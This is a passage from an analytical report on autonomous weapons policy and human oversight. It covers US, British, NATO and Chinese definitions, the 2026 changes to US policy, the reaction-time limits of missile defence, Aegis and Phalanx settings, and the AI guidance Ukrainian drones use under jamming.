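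Compulsory approval comes much earlier, before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins. Three senior officials must agree to it: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that lawyers have examined the weapon, that testers have tried it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it goes wrong. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, the weapon must go through review again.

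This review is also a form of human approval, but it delays a type of weapon and doesn't slow individual shots. The objection that people are too slow for combat therefore doesn't apply to it.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapons from the review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second is operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and the third is operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The second and third exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so a gun that picked out people would not qualify. The fourth is weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

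The exemption for sudden attacks is odd, because a supervisor has the least time to step in when an attack is sudden. The case for it depends on the setting, in which a gun has the narrow job of shooting at missiles close to its own ship and a crew that cannot fire in time may die.

### Three weapons

A pilot who fires an AMRAAM has usually selected an aircraft, so the missile is semi-autonomous, even though nobody approves the target its radar locks on to at the end of the flight. The directive explicitly classes such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures maximise the probability that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. If an airliner strays into view and is hit, the missile still counts as semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on what its users intended. If the pilot fires the same missile into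 a patch of sky where enemy aircraft only seem likely, no operator has selected a target, so the missile is working as an autonomous weapon.

Loitering munitions are small aircraft that circle over an area and dive on a target with an explosive charge. If an operator picks out a truck on the video feed and orders the dive, the weapon is semi-autonomous. Israel's Harpy detects radar signals and attacks their source. A type of radar is not a specific target group, so the Harpy selects its own target and is autonomous. A US programme to build something similar would need the senior review. Adding a video link and an abort button would make the munition operator-supervised, but it would still need the review for attack missions because the exemptions for supervised weapons apply only to defence. A munition that could either attack targets chosen by an operator or select its own would count as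 autonomous, even if a software update added the second ability later.

The Phalanx is a semi-autonomous weapon under direct control and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode. It doesn't need the senior review because it defends a crewed ship against missiles. This classification depends on the weapon's design, so it stays the same even if a missile arrives too fast for the operator to react. But the exemption from review requires supervision, so commanders need specific approval to use the weapon with no one at the console.

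The directive therefore separates weapons well by what an operator selected in advance, but much less well by whether anyone could have prevented a particular shot. The AMRAAM is in the more lightly regulated class, yet it may leave a person less control after launch than a Phalanx with an attentive crew.

### British, NATO and Chinese definitions

Sari notes that most definitions of autonomous weapons are based on the ability to select and engage targets without human intervention. Some governments have set a far higher threshold. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Enemark told a British parliamentary inquiry that disagreement over definitions had often frustrated the Geneva talks on such weapons, because some states insisted on a broad definition of autonomy and others on a narrow one.

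Britain's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft defined autonomy narrowly. An autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose its own way of achieving them. A system that followed programmed rules to a predictable result was only automated. The Royal Navy's Phalanx guns counted as automated, so ministers could promise not to develop autonomous weapons without giving up any weapons they already had. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments.

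The government changed its emphasis in 2022 and now asks for "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". On its face, this wording allows a weapon to select targets as long as people are involved somehow. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records a question in the House of Lords about whether officers would get operational guidance on what the phrase meant. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, quoted in Computer Weekly, calls the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

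British policy may loosen further. The government told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. By mid-2026, officials were considering whether humans must always choose the targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", a remark that Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) repeats. This argument is about competition and gives no reason to think that the machines would choose targets well.

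The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* promises new policy frameworks on the responsible use of AI but does not yet specify their content. The plan gives £100 million over four years to a task force whose projects include AI-enabled swarms. It also funds a "Digital Targeting Web" to connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors". These are the parts of a sense-think-act loop, but the ministry does not specify whether a decider is a person or a program.

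NATO's agreed terminology defines an autonomous system without reference to weapons, as one that decides and acts to reach its goals within set limits, using acquired knowledge and its changing awareness of the situation. Its course of action may be unpredictable. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a collection published by the alliance's transformation command, treat autonomy as a capability that exists within a structure of organisations, policies and human control. On their account, truly autonomous systems exist only in science fiction. This fits the Defense Science Board's view that people supervise everything at some level, and it has the same weakness, because if nothing is truly autonomous, the word cannot be used to identify the weapons that need special care.

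China proposed the most demanding definition in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. It gave lethal autonomous weapons five basic characteristics: they are lethal, act without human intervention or control during the entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban based on this definition would restrict an army very little. A more practical Chinese paper from 2022 separates unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. It in effect accepts a human on the loop, because acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they comply with the laws of war and people can suspend them at any time.

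These definitions classify a Phalanx in automatic mode differently. It is autonomous under US policy and automated under the British doctrine of 2017. Under NATO's wording, the answer depends on whether following a fixed set of firing rules counts as deciding. It is not an autonomous weapon by China's 2018 list, because its crew can switch it off and it does not learn. Two governments that both say they have no autonomous weapons may therefore have quite different arsenals.

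### The 2026 changes in US policy

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without a public announcement, a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure by which US forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV published Bloomberg's account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions". It predicts a change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, which the doctrine doesn't supply.

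"Initiates" is an ambiguous word to base a policy on. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, the computer picks the attack and the officer approves it, so either could be said to have initiated it. AI acting "with human monitoring" could mean level 6, where the monitor has time to stop a mistaken attack, or level 7, where the monitor learns about it only afterwards.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The first claim is stronger than anything in Directive 3000.09. The statement is consistent with the Phalanx's automatic mode only if the gun's programmed rules don't count as AI, or if firing it is not a critical operational decision.

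President Trump ordered a revision of the directive itself in June. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the defense secretary had 90 days to issue an update and must review it every year. The stated aims are to keep up with AI's capabilities and respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not require a person to approve each use of force, and it mentions "human oversight" only in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. It does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. A supervisor on the loop could meet that definition, as could someone who corrects the system only after it has done damage.

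The order followed a dispute over who may set limits on the military use of AI. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who accepted that such weapons might be critical to national defence but thought frontier AI was not yet reliable enough to power them. According to the same report, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The two sides also had no shared definition of "fully autonomous", which is not one of the directive's classes. Trump's memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and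 Leaves Unresolved*, read this as aimed at companies that limit the government's use of their technology. They add that the memorandum makes the chain of command accountable for AI and gives outside regulators no such role.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite of the directive. He asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. These dangers are separate, so the Pentagon could keep the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still weaken the directive a good deal by shortening the tests that inform that judgment.

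The memorandum is dated 5 June, so the deadline fell on 3 September 2026. By early December, the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished a revision and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use autonomous weapons. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) describes plans for a four-star headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together and begin work by October 2027. The deadlines she lists cover career fields for robotics specialists, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not the directive.

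The safeguards in the 2023 text also depend on work that is behind schedule. Under the directive, any weapon that uses AI must be consistent with the Pentagon's Responsible AI plan. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. For now, senior officials reviewing an AI weapon have to judge it against a plan that the Pentagon has only partly carried out.

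## When is a human too slow?

The US directive sets no minimum time for an operator to react, and no single figure would suit every task.

People can be too slow in two ways. Someone steering a machine may make each correction so late that it pushes the machine further off course. Someone making a single decision, such as whether to fire, may reach it after the deadline. Steering more gently can fix the first problem but not the second.

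### Steering with a delay

The hovering drone described earlier returns to its position at a speed proportional to its distance from it. Call that distance x and the gain K. If sensing, thinking and sending the command take τ seconds altogether, the controller is always responding to where the drone was τ seconds ago:

x′(t) = −K x(t − τ)

Here x′(t) is the rate at which the error changes. With no delay, the error shrinks smoothly at any gain. With a delay, the latest command is based on an old error, so the drone is still moving when it gets back to the right spot, and it overshoots. If the gain is too high, each overshoot is larger than the last.

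At the limit of stability, the swings neither grow nor fade, so x follows a steady wave, cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast it swings. Putting that wave into the equation gives

−ω sin(ωt) = −K [cos(ωτ) cos(ωt) + sin(ωτ) sin(ωt)]

The two sides match at every moment only if cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = K sin(ωτ). The smallest solution is ωτ = π/2, which gives ω = K, so the limit is Kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. At that limit, a full swing lasts four times the delay, so each correction arrives a quarter of a swing late and pushes hardest just as the drone passes the place where it should stop.

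*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) describes three ranges of Kτ. Up to 1/e, about 0.37, the error can die away without any swinging. Between 0.37 and 1.57, the drone swings, but less each time. Above 1.57, the swings grow without bound.

| Delay | Typical cause | No swinging up to | Stable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | Onboard computer | K = 37 per second | K = 157 per second |
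| 250 milliseconds | Person reacting to a simple signal | K = 1.5 per second | K = 6.3 per second |
| 1.5 seconds | Person reacting to something unexpected | K = 0.25 per second | K = 1.05 per second |

The drone in the earlier example had a gain of 1 per second. A person with a quarter-second delay could hold it in place smoothly. With a 1.5-second delay, the same gain is barely stable, and the drone would swing back and forth for a long time before settling. The person could still control it by cutting the gain to a quarter of that value, but corrections would be much slower. Tilt and motor speed need far higher gains, so the computer should run those loops.

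Skilled people partly overcome the limit by predicting. The equation assumes a controller that reacts only to the last error it measured, but a driver sees a bend coming and turns the wheel before the car drifts. Similarly, a practised drone pilot centres the stick before the drone reaches its target position. Prediction works while the surroundings behave as expected, but when a sudden gust hits, the pilot can respond only after the ordinary reaction time.

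This is a good reason to automate stabilisation, but it does not apply to a person who approves a target once, because a single yes-or-no decision has no gain and cannot oscillate.

### A missile over the horizon

For a single decision, the question is how many seconds remain once everything else has taken its share. At sea the sum starts with the horizon. Radar waves travel almost straight while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them, so a ship cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, and allowing for the slight bending of the waves by the atmosphere, the range is about

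distance = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is nearly 28 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in 92 seconds if it travels at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds if it travels at 900 metres per second.

The crew cannot use all of that time. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose they need ten seconds to track and identify the missile, their interceptor averages 900 metres per second, and they want to destroy the missile at least three kilometres from the ship.

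| | Slower missile | Faster missile |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon to ship | 92.2 seconds | 30.7 seconds |
| Last three kilometres | −10.0 | −3.3 |
| Interceptor's flight | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Tracking and identification | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Left for the decision | 68.9 seconds | 14.1 seconds |

A cautious captain would also want time for a second shot. If it takes three seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed, the captain has to launch it earlier so that it meets the missile further out. That leaves about 60 seconds to decide about the slower missile and 1.4 seconds to decide about the faster one.

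Drills give some idea of how quickly crews decide. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked on Pentagon autonomy policy, describes watching sailors at a training centre in Virginia manually target a simulated object and launch a missile in well under a minute. In the example above, a crew must launch within 79 seconds of detecting the slower missile and within 24 seconds of detecting the faster one. The crew in the drill, who faced only one target and knew it was coming, would have met the first deadline comfortably but might have missed the second.

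The fighting in the Red Sea is a harder test. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said in a 2024 *60 Minutes* broadcast that a destroyer captain had about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a ballistic missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni militia (transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Commander Justin Smith, captain of the USS Mason, said the crew could detect such missiles one to two minutes before they arrived. These figures describe the time available, which may differ from the time a captain takes. Still, four American warships had by then shot down more than a dozen of these missiles, so trained people who expect an attack can evidently act in the time available.

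Crews do some of their thinking well before an attack. Before Houthi forces attacked the USS Stockdale, its crew used analysis from a naval base to adjust the radar and their tactics at least three times in six to nine hours, as Cooper explained in Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025). A captain who has decided in advance what an attack will look like has fewer decisions to make when it comes.

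Even with preparation, a person is too slow to take part in firing the defences that armoured vehicles carry against anti-tank missiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. To stop one fired from ten metres, the system has to react in half a millisecond. A person takes most of 300 milliseconds just to respond to a light, without making any judgement about it. All 17 models they found carry out the whole engagement without human approval.

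### Phalanx and Aegis

The Phalanx gun has nearly as little time to react, because it deals with whatever gets past a ship's other defences. The *60 Minutes* broadcast reported that an American destroyer in the Red Sea used one against a cruise missile a mile away. At 300 metres per second, the missile was about five seconds away.

In automatic mode, the gun's software checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed is within limits the crew can adjust, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. These simple tests concern motion, so they cannot establish what the object is. Guns like this rarely have equipment that interrogates an aircraft electronically to find out whether it is friendly. The current version has a camera that lets operators identify a target by eye before firing, according to *Last line of defense* by RTX, the gun's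 maker, but they need time to look.

A mistake can also leave the ship short of ammunition. The gun fires 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute from a 1,550-round magazine, according to General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), so it can run out in 21 to 31 seconds.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised automatic defences for attacks in which human approval would come too late. In a 2026 interview for Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz said about 40 militaries had deployed autonomous weapons. The 2015 paper acknowledges that supervisors may be unable to prevent a wrongful engagement and may only be able to stop the system from continuing. An abort button is still worth having because it can reduce the number of wrongful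 bursts, but it cannot replace a check before the first one.

Aegis shows how a navy can use automation while keeping more of the decision. It connects the radar and weapons of more than 80 American warships, and it can track over 100 objects at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). *Army of None* describes four settings:

- **Manual:** sailors carry out each engagement themselves.
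- **Semi-Auto:** the computer does part of the calculation needed to hit the target, and a person decides whether to fire.
- **Auto SM:** the computer does more of the work, but a person must still act before a missile leaves.
- **Auto-Special:** the computer fires at anything that meets its criteria unless someone intervenes.

Two of the three automated settings therefore keep a human in the loop. A crew can also mix settings, for instance by requiring approval to fire at aircraft while letting the computer fire at cruise missiles without it.

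The ship's officers start writing the firing rules months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. When the ship reaches its patrol area, the crew tests the rules with the weapons disconnected to find out whether anything in the area would trigger the rules by mistake. Only the captain, or someone the captain has authorized in writing, can activate the rules.

Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no automatic rules active. He thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. The danger is that a watch of ten or twelve people could be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats when several cruise missiles arrive from different directions.

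In the drills, Semi-Auto cut the time to fire by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds. Even then, an officer kept a hand on a key that physically disconnects the weapons, connecting them just before the shot and disconnecting them right after. In a final run, the crew let the computer fire, then pressed a button to destroy their own missile in flight.

Turning a key just before each shot amounts to an approval gate, whatever the setting is called. This was practical because the sailors faced one target at a time. In a mass attack, they would have to leave the key on and would control the system mainly through the rules they had written and tested beforehand.

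*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. Aegis is a partial counterexample. Its captains can change a good deal after that point, but only because its engineers gave them rules they could read, edit and test.

### Taking the controls from a pilot

The F-16 fighter has an automatic system that overrides the pilot to prevent a fatal crash into the ground. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target, or because a hard turn has drained blood from the brain and left them unconscious and unable to react.

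The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. Its software constantly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It also works out the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. When that escape path is about to touch the ground, the system takes control, flies the manoeuvre and hands the aircraft back. The pilot can override the system.

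The engineers worried about nuisance activations, in which the system takes the controls from a pilot who is flying low on purpose and is about to pull up anyway. In combat, that could expose the aircraft to enemy fire, and a pilot who no longer trusted the system might switch it off. They therefore ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding collisions third. To meet the second requirement, the system waits until an alert pilot would already have started to recover.

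A warning must come earlier than an automatic recovery would begin, because it has to leave time for the pilot to respond. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second loses nearly 190 metres of height in a 1.5-second response time, so the warning must sound at least that much higher. Many of those warnings would reach pilots who were already pulling up. In this case human slowness causes false alarms as well as late responses, and automation reduces both.

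In 2016 a student pilot training in Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student to recover, and the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the jet out of the dive. By the early 2020s, the US Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance is good evidence that a machine should sometimes act without asking, but the evidence only partly applies to weapons. An aircrew and a Phalanx crew both want to survive, but only the Phalanx faces an enemy who may be trying to fool it. A needless burst from the gun can also kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, while a needless activation of the avoidance system usually just spoils a manoeuvre.

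### The machine-speed argument

The case against human approval goes well beyond last-second defences. In May 2026 The Cipher Brief, a national-security website, published an opinion essay arguing that a person at the "decide" step of Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act cycle limits the speed of the whole cycle. AI can cut the time for observing and orienting almost to zero, but it cannot speed up the person. An adversary willing to remove the human step will complete the cycle orders of magnitude faster.

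Human approval is the bottleneck when every other step is fast. If the machine's work takes a tenth of a second and approval takes ten seconds, removing approval makes the cycle about a hundred times faster. While approval remains, better sensors and processors would hardly help, because the machine's work takes so little of the total time.

The essay starts with cyber defence, where it considers the case easiest to make. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker kept by a coalition of security researchers, which measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. According to the essay, that average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projected that it would fall to one hour by the end of 2026 and one minute by 2028. AI systems can now find flaws, write the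 code to exploit them and propose repairs, so a defender who sends every repair to a person for review may still be waiting when the attack comes.

An average of this kind can include only flaws that attackers exploited, and it measures the time only until someone first noticed an attack. A particular hospital or bank may have much longer before an attacker reaches it, or no time at all. The figures also leave out how much of the repair time goes to review. If a company needs 48 hours to test and install a patch and two hours to approve it, removing the approval shortens the job by only 4 percent. But cutting an infected computer off from the network takes about a second, so a ten-minute wait for permission would be almost the whole delay.

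That comparison supports automating some defensive actions but not others. The essay similarly calls for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from effects that spread. A security team could let software isolate a laptop immediately, since someone can reconnect it an hour later, but require human approval before the software shuts down a hospital's patient records. As with Aegis, people would decide in advance for a defined class of cases.

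The essay also argues that a reviewer who repeats the machine's analysis cancels out the time it saved, and that there seems little point in having a reviewer who doesn't. But checking an answer is often much quicker than producing it. Software may need thousands of radar readings to conclude that an aircraft is hostile, while an officer may need one look at an airline timetable to see that it probably isn't. The essay accepts that such sanity checks catch obvious errors and that reviewers do useful work in some jobs. It objects to reviewers who can't check anything and so delay decisions without making them safer.

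One example used against human-in-the-loop control has little to do with speed. Microsoft employed engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and paid Americans to enter the changes for them. Many of these "digital escorts" did not understand the code they were approving. Neither more time nor a faster cycle would have helped them much. They needed more expertise, or the authority to refuse changes they couldn't follow.

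The essay is more cautious about weapons. It gives no timings for strikes, acknowledges that the evidence for trusting most autonomous military systems does not yet exist, and warns that full autonomy without that evidence risks irreversible errors. Where human review is no longer a real check, the essay presents two remedies as acceptable. One is to slow the system or narrow its task until a person can check it, which keeps the approval gate. The other is to admit that the system is autonomous and design its controls accordingly.

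### How many decisions are short of seconds?

Most targeting is slower than missile defence. A cruise missile can take several hours to reach its target, as Scharre and Horowitz point out, so a minute spent on approval before launch adds very little delay. They calculate that the Harpy, which hunts for radars, can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. A weapon that can circle that long could often wait for human approval, provided the request and the reply can get through enemy jamming.

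A mobile launcher may fire and drive off within minutes, and a radar crew may transmit only briefly, so human approval may come too late. Even then, it may be more useful to speed up a step other than the approval. If an analyst takes twenty minutes to find the launcher in satellite pictures and an officer takes one minute to approve the strike, automating the search saves far more time than removing the officer.

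Faster machines can also give people longer to think. In the missile example, the crew spent ten seconds on tracking and identification. If software did that work in two, the captain would have 22 seconds to decide about the faster missile instead of 14. A navy could use the saved time to make a better decision whenever the total still fits the deadline, although the Cipher Brief essay treats the human share of the cycle as the part left to cut.

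A faster decision is useful only if it is good enough. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes decided in the time they had and shot down an airliner. Requiring human approval is justified when it prevents more harm by catching mistakes than it causes by delaying shots. If a missile is five seconds away over open sea, waiting will probably get people killed and a check is unlikely to find a mistake. Approval is justified before a strike on a truck parked in a town, where waiting is less likely to do harm and a check is more likely to find a mistake.

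William Kennedy, who worked on nuclear submarines and reactor safety, told Scharre that automatic systems may be more reliable than people in emergencies that engineers have studied beforehand, but that people are needed for events nobody planned for. But unplanned events can also happen quickly. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the first chain of failures took thirteen seconds, and the operators took two hours to discover that a valve had stuck open. The operators were far too slow to respond to the start of the accident, and the automatic safety systems reacted in time but did not correct its cause.

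### When both sides speed up

Comparing a fast adversary with a slow defender leaves out the case where both are fast. Suppose two navies have systems that answer each hostile act with one 20 percent larger. After ten steps, the response is more than six times the size of the original incident. If each step takes a day, their governments have ten days to find out that the first shot was an accident, but if each takes a second, they have only ten seconds. The responses are the same size either way, but at the faster speed nobody outside the loop has time to stop them.

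A pause matters most where nuclear weapons are involved. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov's job was to report the warning, and other people would have decided whether to retaliate. One correct guess does not prove that officers usually guess well, but in this case a person with a few minutes to think caught the machine's error.

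Leaders have less and less time to decide how to respond to an attack. *Military AI autonomy and the machine* reports that General O'Shaughnessy's 2020 appeal to senators concerned threats such as hypersonic missiles. Faster detection could give leaders more time, and so could automatic interception, because an effective defence reduces the pressure to retaliate at once. Automatic retaliation, however, would remove the chance to discover that the warning was false before striking back.

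The risk of escalation is lowest for weapons like the Phalanx, which mostly destroy incoming missiles near the ship they protect. It grows when a system can strike back at a launcher, a headquarters or a computer network in another country. Escalation continues only if both sides keep responding, so requiring human approval on one side can interrupt it even if the other side has no such requirement. The side that pauses must be able to survive any attacks that arrive while it waits, which favours combining fast automatic defences with slow, human decisions to attack.

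## What happens when the radio link fails or operators are too few?

A captain who approves a shot on a warship is close to the weapon, but a drone pilot may be 20 kilometres from the drone, so approval depends on radio. The drone has to send a picture clear enough for the pilot to judge, and the pilot's answer has to get back. Live video contains far more data than a "yes", so a weak link may still carry an approval when it can no longer carry a picture good enough to base that approval on.

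### When nobody answers

Engineers have to settle beforehand what the machine will do if the link drops. An armed drone has four main options.

| Option | When it works well | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone can find its own way home | The attack fails, the enemy may follow the drone to its crew, and a live explosive comes back with it |
| Loiter | The interruption is short | The battery drains, the target may leave, and a drone circling inside a jammed area stays cut off |
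| Abort | Nobody is underneath | The crew loses the drone, and an unexploded charge may be left on the ground |
| Continue on earlier authority | The earlier decision is still right | Nobody can correct a mistake or react to a change |

The small attack drones used in Ukraine often cannot return. Jamming can block satellite positioning as well as the pilot's signal, and many lack the battery for a return trip. Since the crew expects to lose the drone anyway, they give up little by letting it continue.

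A drone that loses its radio link can keep flying without attacking. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "cruise control" mode that holds a drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area. If the link comes back on the far side, the pilot resumes control, looks for a target and decides whether to attack.

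If the drone does attack without a link, the time since the last human decision matters. At 25 metres per second, the drone covers the last 100 metres in four seconds and the last kilometre in 40. Little is likely to change in four seconds, but in 40 seconds a family could walk up to a parked truck.

### Jamming and onboard guidance in Ukraine

A jammer fills the drone's radio channel with noise. Whether the pilot's commands get through depends on which signal is stronger at the drone, and in open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres away and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres away, the jammer is 50 times closer and its signal arrives 2,500 times stronger. An attacking drone flies away from its pilot and towards the jammer, so the jammer's advantage grows until impact.

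According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Pilots therefore tended to lose control in the last stretch of the flight, where steering matters most. Even a working link could lag by two to three seconds, enough time for a truck at 60 kilometres per hour to travel 33 to 50 metres.

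Ukrainian companies responded by putting a small computer and camera on the drone. The pilot flies until the target is visible and marks it on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone towards it. If the pilot marks the target before the drone enters the jammed area, the drone can continue the attack after losing the link. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that this guidance covers roughly the last 100 to 1,000 metres. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex recalls a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank, and says it would have been impossible without such help.

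In the best available estimate, from CSIS, about 10 to 20 percent of attacks succeed under manual control and about 70 to 80 percent succeed with onboard guidance. These are informed estimates, not trial results, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the guidance. The gain also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so guidance would roughly double their rate. A hit means landing within a "reasonable radius", which is enough to disable a tank but may miss its weakest point.

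In July 2024, a Ukrainian official predicted a rate of about 80 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor, so some interviewees may have been repeating that forecast. A large improvement is still plausible, because guidance removes the need for radio where radio fails most.

Guided drones were rare at first. Ukraine ordered about 10,000 in 2024, out of nearly two million drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that guidance spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025, and in 2026 to fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front. Official statistics don't show how much the hit rate has changed since. Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026) reports 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025, but that total leaves out misses and combines guided and manual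 drones.

### Finishing an attack or choosing the target

With this kind of guidance, the pilot still has to approve the attack by marking a target, and software then finishes it. US policy would class the drone as semi-autonomous.

Other drones search for targets themselves. A weapons expert quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them. Another Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, looks for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment, according to the Financial Times. If nobody confirms the target later, the person who launches such a drone has approved only an area and a list of categories. At 150 kilometres per hour, a 100-mile flight takes over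 an hour, so that approval also comes much longer before the strike than a pilot's lock-on does.

Jamming is a good reason to let software finish an attack. It justifies letting software choose the target only if the pilot cannot get a usable picture of the target before the link fails. That may well be the case far behind the front, but it often isn't for a short-range drone whose pilot can see a tank from a kilometre away.

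On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Operators had sent it to the station, but its software chose what to attack there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. Its makers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target. Similar drones had no remote-control antennas, which suggests nobody could have approved or cancelled the final choice of target.

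An approval gate might not have saved those three people. The operators had already picked a petrol station in a city, and an approver who shared their aims would probably have agreed. Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous drones against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Its former defence minister said those tests killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*.

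### How many vehicles can one person run?

A perfect link is no use if the operator is busy with another drone. Roboticists estimate an operator's capacity from two durations. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before leaving it alone again. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University helped develop the resulting measure, called fan-out, in the early 2000s:

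fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can operate alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7. While one drone operates alone, the operator has time to attend to six others.

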